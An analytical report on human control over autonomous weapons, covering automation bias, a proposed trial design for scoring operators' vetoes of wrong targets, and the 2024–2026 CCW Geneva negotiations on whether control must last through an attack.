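The missiles in this experiment were highly automated, so the operators did not have to steer them, but they still had to make decisions, which took time. To show that one person can supervise 20 munitions, a manufacturer would have to measure how often all 20 require a decision at once.

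Cummings warned about automation bias in time-critical work in a 2004 conference paper. ARI quotes the paper as advising against higher levels of automation in such settings because of the risks and because no automated aid is perfectly reliable. ARI also cites it for the finding that people under time pressure scrutinise a machine's recommendations less. If so, a short window would make some vetoes late and keep operators from considering others at all.

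### What carries over to trained crews

Weapon operators may need more or less time to intervene than drivers do. A driver reading a magazine has to find the wheel and the road again, while an operator who is already watching the video can skip that step. But a driver mostly has to avoid hitting things, which is usually easier than judging from above whether a man is carrying a rifle or a shovel. Drivers' takeover times are probably a reasonable guide to how alerts, distraction and repetition affect people, but a poor guide to the number of seconds an operator needs.

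The online volunteers had no training, no rules of engagement and no officer beside them. Trained crews should recognise vehicles better and know more about the weapon's weaknesses. But training does not necessarily remove the bias, and Patriot crews had even learned to trust their system. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed earlier experiments in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that automation bias affects both experts and beginners, in teams and alone, and that neither training nor instructions could prevent it.

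The difference in stakes between a simulation and combat is the hardest to correct for. Participants in a simulator are in no physical danger, and only five of the 129 takeover studies used a real car. Participants in a drone experiment might follow a robot out of politeness or boredom. Fear might make a real crew more careful, or it might make them rely more on the machine's assessment. The experiments don't show which of these effects to expect. They do establish that many people abandon a correct judgment when a machine's output contradicts it, even when they are in no danger.

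Published trials that score trained weapon crews on their vetoes are hard to find. A programme that uses an abort window as evidence of human control will therefore probably have to run its own trials.

### A trial that scores vetoes

Suppose testers want to check the assumption that operators of the invented munition with the earlier alert need no more than nine seconds in 95% of attacks. They recruit 60 operators who have completed the normal training course, including some who are slow or tired. The operators use the real console, with its real delays, and simulated video. Each supervises 100 attacks over several days.

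In five of each operator's attacks, the munition picks a wrong target, such as an ambulance or a friendly vehicle. Some targets are lawful when the alert appears but become wrong a few seconds later, for example when a child climbs out of one. An independent panel decides beforehand which targets are wrong and removes any its members disagree about. The operators know that the munition can make mistakes, but not when or how often.

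Wrong targets have to be rare in the trial, because people respond faster when they expect to intervene. Drivers took control one second faster the second time they were asked, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. If half of the targets were wrong, operators would be waiting for the next one, and the trial would measure a level of alertness that nobody maintains in service. Keeping wrong targets rare requires many simulated attacks, since at a rate of 5%, 6,000 attacks yield only 300 wrong targets.

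The results might look like this:

| Target | Veto in time | Veto too late | No veto | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 240 | 15 | 45 | 300 |
| Right | 171 | 9 | 5,520 | 5,700 |

A timing test would show that about 94 percent of all vetoes came in time, just short of the assumed 95. A test of overall accuracy would give 96 percent, the share of attacks that ended as they should have. But an operator who never touched the key would have scored 95 percent on that test, because most targets were right. Operators stopped only 240 of the 300 wrong attacks, or 80 percent, and this figure matters most.

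The average response time is too favourable because it leaves out the 45 wrong attacks that nobody vetoed, which have no response time to include. A fair analysis would treat them as cases in which no response had come by the deadline.

Operators also stopped 3 percent of the attacks on correct targets. Testers have to report this figure alongside the 80 percent, because an operator who vetoed every attack would stop every attack on a wrong target. How many needless aborts a commander should accept depends on the mission. For a munition that can circle back and attack again, 3 percent is probably acceptable.

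The 45 missed targets need further investigation because they could have several causes. An eye tracker can show whether the operator looked at the target. In a random tenth of the attacks, the testers could also freeze the screen at the deadline and ask the operator what the target is and how sure they feel. An operator who never looked may need a louder alert. One who looked at the ambulance and saw an army truck needs a better picture or better training. Some may have recognised the ambulance but hesitated to overrule the machine, which is a matter for their commanders.

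To measure automation bias, the testers show a second group the same video without the munition's choice of target and ask which vehicles are lawful targets. If this group recognises 92 percent of the wrong targets within nine seconds, the operators with a veto did 12 percentage points worse because of the way the system presents its choice. The testers could also show a third group the munition's choice and require them to approve each attack. Comparing the three groups would show how much of the difference comes from the recommendation and how much from the rule that an attack proceeds unless the operator objects.

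The testers can then vary the length of the window. If operators stop 80 percent of wrong attacks with nine seconds and 93 percent with 20, a longer window would save lives. If they still stop only 80 percent with 20 seconds, the extra time won't help and the programme should work on the display or the training. The testers should also vary the number of munitions per operator and the quality of the picture. Each combination requires its own set of wrong targets, because even 300 of them leave the 80 percent figure uncertain by about 5 points either way. The uncertainty is larger if a few operators account for most of the misses.

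Engineers can use these results instead of guessing the response times in their simulations. They should draw each simulated operator's response time and decision together, from trial runs with a similar picture and workload.

The trial also allows a requirement to cover more than time. For example, it could require trained operators to stop at least 95 of every 100 attacks on wrong targets before the intervention deadline, and no more than 3 of every 100 attacks on right ones. The munition in the example clearly fails this requirement, although its operators get the full time promised.

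Operators will always know they are in a trial, and their habits will change after a year of using the weapon. Armed forces could therefore keep planting wrong targets during routine training, just as airport scanners occasionally show baggage screeners a fake weapon. This becomes more important as the munition improves. If it picks a wrong target only once in 1,000 attacks, most operators will never see a real error, and the planted targets will be their only practice at stopping an attack.

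## The Geneva talks on whether control must last through the attack

A trial can measure how often operators stop a wrong attack, but governments do not agree that an operator must be able to stop one. Some think a commander can control a weapon well enough by limiting what, where and when it may attack. Governments argued about this in Geneva from 2024 to 2026, in expert talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs through separate protocols. The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a text.

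Informal meetings on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and members decided in 2016 to set up an expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group's latest task was to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", so the elements could end up in a treaty or remain guidance.

### How the wording changed

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising a single draft, known as the rolling text. The December version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Belgium later described "human judgment and control" as already a compromise, because many states had wanted "meaningful human control".

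In July 2026 the chair turned the text into a draft report. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) and the *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) both describe the draft's main measures. The chair then proposed changes, which delegates debated on 1 September. The automatic transcript of that debate, in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), may contain small errors in wording.

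| Subject | December 2025 | July 2026 | 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Human judgment and control", not necessarily constant and direct | "Control and human judgment"; people may exercise control directly or indirectly |
| Limits on an operation | Types of target, duration, area, number of engagements | The same four | Number of engagements removed |
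| Permitted targets | Military objects only | Restriction removed | Restriction still absent |
| Changes to the mission | No significant change by the system without human intervention | Only a human can change the targets and mission | No substantial change unless a human makes or authorises it |
| Stopping the weapon | Deactivation "in a timely manner", and/or self-destruction or a similar mechanism | Deactivation or neutralisation | Deactivation or neutralisation "in a timely manner" |

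None of the three versions sets a time limit in numbers, so a limit on duration could be ten minutes or ten months. The Red Cross delegate pointed out that the measures specify no maximum area or operating time, and argued that states therefore had no reason to weaken them further.

The "and/or" in the December version also allowed a weapon that nobody could call back. For example, a munition that destroyed itself after six hours would have met the deactivation clause even if it had no radio to receive an abort command.

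Denmark welcomed the removal of the limit on the number of engagements, while Norway, Nigeria and the Red Cross wanted the limit restored. Norway accepted that "scale of operation" covered the idea, but said that capping the number of attacks before a new authorisation is needed would be a very practical safeguard. A time limit cannot replace this cap, because a system that attacks once a minute could repeat the same mistake 60 times in an hour. A cap of three would stop it after the third attack.

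The Red Cross also wanted to bring back the restriction on targets and limit them to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Its working paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then goes back to carrying civilians before the strike. A commander's judgment about the bus can be out of date within minutes, while a judgment about a tank usually stays accurate for longer. Restricting the targets therefore reduces how often someone has to intervene late in an attack.

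The United States objected to "in a timely manner", arguing that international humanitarian law, the law on the conduct of war, does not impose time limits on weapons in the abstract. It proposed that states deactivate a weapon, as far as feasible, once the weapon no longer serves its military purpose. The American delegate took this wording from the convention's rules on mines, Amended Protocol II.

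But the same protocol sets numerical limits for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10 percent may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. CCW members have already agreed to deadlines with required success rates, although these limit how long a device stays dangerous and don't provide a way to call off an attack.

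### Singapore's objection

The main dispute on 1 September was about what happens after a commander decides that an attack would be lawful. Under the chair's wording, people could exercise control indirectly "provided they determine" that using the weapon would comply with the law. Norway read this as suggesting that a decision before activation is enough. Pakistan feared that a commander could make such a decision in good faith and have no further duty, whatever the weapon then did.

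Ireland proposed that people must also "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the system's operation. It stated that this did not mean constant direct human control.

Singapore's delegate replied that the phrase did seem to imply constant control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and be impossible in practice. In air defence, threats arrive within seconds. The delegate said a person is unlikely to have "the cognitive ability or the capacity to intervene meaningfully" in that time.

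Singapore is probably right about individual shots. If an air defence system has to fire within five seconds of detecting a missile, an operator who needs 8.2 seconds, as the invented munition's operator does, could not veto the first shot. But "the operation of the system" may last much longer than one interception. A battery might be switched on for 12 hours and fire for only 20 seconds. The rest of the time, its crew could narrow the area it covers, hold fire when an airliner approaches or switch it off.

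Norway's reply fits this distinction. Its delegate said the Irish wording meant only that if the law requires a judgment at some point, people must be able to apply that judgment to the system at that point. On this reading, a crew does not need a veto during the final seconds unless the law requires a judgment then.

Control must sometimes last through the attack. Norway referred to the duty of constant care in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which it reads as requiring people to reassess an attack as circumstances change. The same article requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. If a weapon sends back no pictures, this does not become apparent to anyone, so the duty to cancel or suspend is not triggered. A right to intervene is therefore of little use without a rule on what the operator must be able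 to see.

Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. A diligent commander can satisfy a duty of care even with a weapon that nobody can stop. Capacity is also easier to test, because testers can send a wave-off and time the response. Judging a commander's care requires reconstructing what the commander knew and could have found out.

Finland shared Singapore's and Germany's concerns and wanted to delete "throughout the operation of the system". Its delegate said that all weapons have "a point of no return", which this report calls the commit point. The delegate added that an autonomous weapon's own software can abort an attack at any point.

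That goes too far, because software cannot turn a munition that no longer has room to turn. But it can call off an attack later than a person can. Software that recognised a child instantly would need only the 1.2 seconds the invented munition takes to break off, instead of the full 11 seconds in the time budget. This advantage depends on whether the software can recognise the child at all.

### Four positions on control

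The Red Cross told the meeting that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. It said the law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. Controlling the effects does not by itself require a live link. But the Red Cross treated all the listed measures, including timely deactivation, as a minimum that states may not make optional. It would add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

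Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group, urged states to adopt the July draft or a stronger one. It wanted the text to keep the limits on operations and the ability to deactivate the weapon, and to apply "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Pakistan worried that the new word order, "control and human judgment", could suggest a machine controlling itself. Israel supported the new order because "human judgment and control" might imply that someone must supervise the weapon continuously.

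The United States said that three measures are always necessary when a military attacks with autonomous weapons: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit harm to civilians. Intervention was not one of them. To address Ireland's worry that a long time could pass between a human judgment and its effects, the United States proposed measures "to the extent feasible to redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement". This comes close to an abort requirement, but "to the extent feasible" allows the same circular argument about a missing radio as Senator Kelly's bill.

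Russia set out its view later in September, at a preparatory meeting whose transcript appears in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It called human control important for complying with the law, but said states should decide its "specific forms and methods" for themselves, which would let each state choose its own abort time or set none. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and expected autonomous weapons to bring large humanitarian advantages.

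### Control through limits set beforehand

Several governments, including Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States, argue that people can control a weapon through decisions they make before an attack. For example, a commander might allow a munition to attack only military radars, inside one valley, for 40 minutes. The commander can spend hours setting these limits and consult a lawyer, which nobody can do during a missile attack.

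In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), Kate Devitt develops this into the advance control directive. She models it on the advance care directive in medicine, in which patients record the treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. A commander would authorise in advance what an autonomous system may do when events move too fast for people to follow or too slowly for anyone to stay attentive.

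A directive for an air defence battery could permit fire only until 18:00, and only at objects descending towards the base faster than 600 metres per second. It could also forbid fire at anything that answers a friendly identification signal. This would deal with Singapore's problem, because the commander would have made the decision before the missile appeared. The medical comparison is weaker in one respect, because patients accept the risk of a badly written directive for themselves, whereas a commander's directive puts other people at risk.

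Timing tests can check a good deal of this kind of control. Testers can search for a run in which the battery fires after 18:00, or in which the munition attacks in minute 41. They can also limit how old a human judgment may be when the weapon acts on it:

`always (release → earlier(0, 1800) a person confirms the limits)`

This rule forbids any release unless someone has confirmed the limits within the last half hour. If civilian vehicles enter the valley at random, on average once every two hours, there is a 22 percent chance that at least one has entered by half an hour after the last check. With a ten-minute limit, the chance is 8 percent. Calculations like this could set a number for "duration" based on how quickly a place changes.

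No such test can show that the limits were sensible. In 2003 the Patriot battery applied limits that people had set in advance, and the British Tornado met them. A commander who presses "confirm" every half hour without looking at new pictures also satisfies the rule. The directive covers only situations that its author thought of or that happen to fall under a general clause.

### Control as a live power to stop

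Sri Lanka took the strictest position on 1 September. Its delegate called indirect control "a critical legal loophole" that would let machines carry out attacks without anyone supervising them in real time. The delegate also feared that militaries would cite the operational context whenever they wanted less control. Sri Lanka was still open to a compromise.

The argument for keeping the power to intervene during an attack is that even good limits set beforehand go out of date. A person who watches the attack can react to a child, a surrender or a Red Cross flag that nobody expected. The counterarguments are the speed of some attacks, jamming and the number of weapons one person may have to watch.

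An abort window fits this view of control closely, and testers can measure one directly. They can also check a government's claim that intervention is impossible. For each type of threat, they would measure the time from detection to the last useful moment to fire and compare it with the time trained crews need to intervene. A battery's crew might have three seconds against a ballistic missile but 90 against a slow drone. Singapore's argument would then justify automatic fire at the missile but not at the drone.

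Measuring the abort window does not show whether the operator will use it well, as the experiments on automation bias suggest. It also does not show whether the attack should have been ordered. A munition may pass every abort test even if a commander sends it into a crowded market and relies on the operator to call it off.

### Responding to reasons

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for control, neither of which requires a person to hold a stop button. The tracking condition requires the system, including the people and institutions around it, to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the facts that bear on them. The tracing condition requires that an outcome be traceable to at least one person, in design or use, who understands both what the system can do and that others may justly hold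 them responsible for its effects.

On this account, a person can press the button that authorises an attack and still lack meaningful control. For example, an operator might approve every target because the software has labelled it "hostile", without knowing how it assigns that label. The attacks then do not respond to the operator's reasons, and the operator does not understand the system well enough to satisfy the tracing condition. A well-informed commander who sets narrow limits might have more meaningful control, even without watching the attack.

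Part of tracking has a time limit that testers can measure. If a child climbs out of the truck, the munition or its operator has to respond while the attack can still be stopped. Testers can simulate the attack with the child appearing at different moments and find the latest one at which the attack still stops. Someone would have to list the other reasons to stop, such as an ambulance or a raised white flag, and testers would have to repeat the simulation for each. The munition might also stop for the wrong reason in a test, perhaps because the child's shadow disrupted its camera image, and then fail to stop on a cloudy day.

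Tracing is harder to turn into a timing requirement. A log can record that a major authorised the attack at 09:14, but not whether the major understood the weapon. Testers could ask the major to predict what the weapon will do in 50 simulated scenes. An officer who gets 47 right understands it better than one who gets 30, so the test would be useful even though it doesn't involve a deadline.

Pakistan made a related argument on 2 September, according to another United Nations transcript, about four terms in the draft: predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The delegate said that people can judge a weapon's expected effects only if its behaviour is predictable, and that this judgment is meaningful only if the weapon behaves consistently. The delegate added that without traceability and explainability, nobody can establish afterwards who was responsible. Russia did not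 reply directly, but it had told the same meeting that it did not understand how the terms would apply in practice. It offered to help define them.

### A consensus report and an unfinished instrument

The chair circulated a revised report on 3 September. Most delegations that spoke were willing to accept it or were close to doing so, though Norway called it a "razor-thin landing zone", according to the United Nations. On the evening of Friday, 4 September, the chair proposed stopping the clock so that talks could continue past the formal deadline, and the group adopted its report early on Saturday morning.

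The adopted text affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment. But Russia and the United States insisted on changes that weakened it, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The group deleted references to ethical considerations and to design and development, along with all four terms that Pakistan had defended. Without the terms "predictability" and "reliability", the text gives less guidance on how a commander could anticipate a weapon's effects, which matters most when nobody can intervene later.

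According to the United Nations, Türkiye stated for the record before the adoption that the text should not be read as requiring constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Austria said afterwards that the outcome fell well short of its expectations but gave states a solid basis for negotiations. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that by then supported negotiating binding rules.

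The convention's review conference in November had to decide whether to open negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority initially backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and during the last night the majority gave up one phrase after another. The proposal still mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions" at about two in the morning on 21 November, but no longer did by half past three.

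States agreed in the end to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but left open what it will contain and whether it will be binding. Because consensus is required, Russia and the United States can each still block a binding protocol. Løvold concludes that governments that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did that in the 1990s and had a treaty by 1997, but neither Russia nor the United States has joined it.
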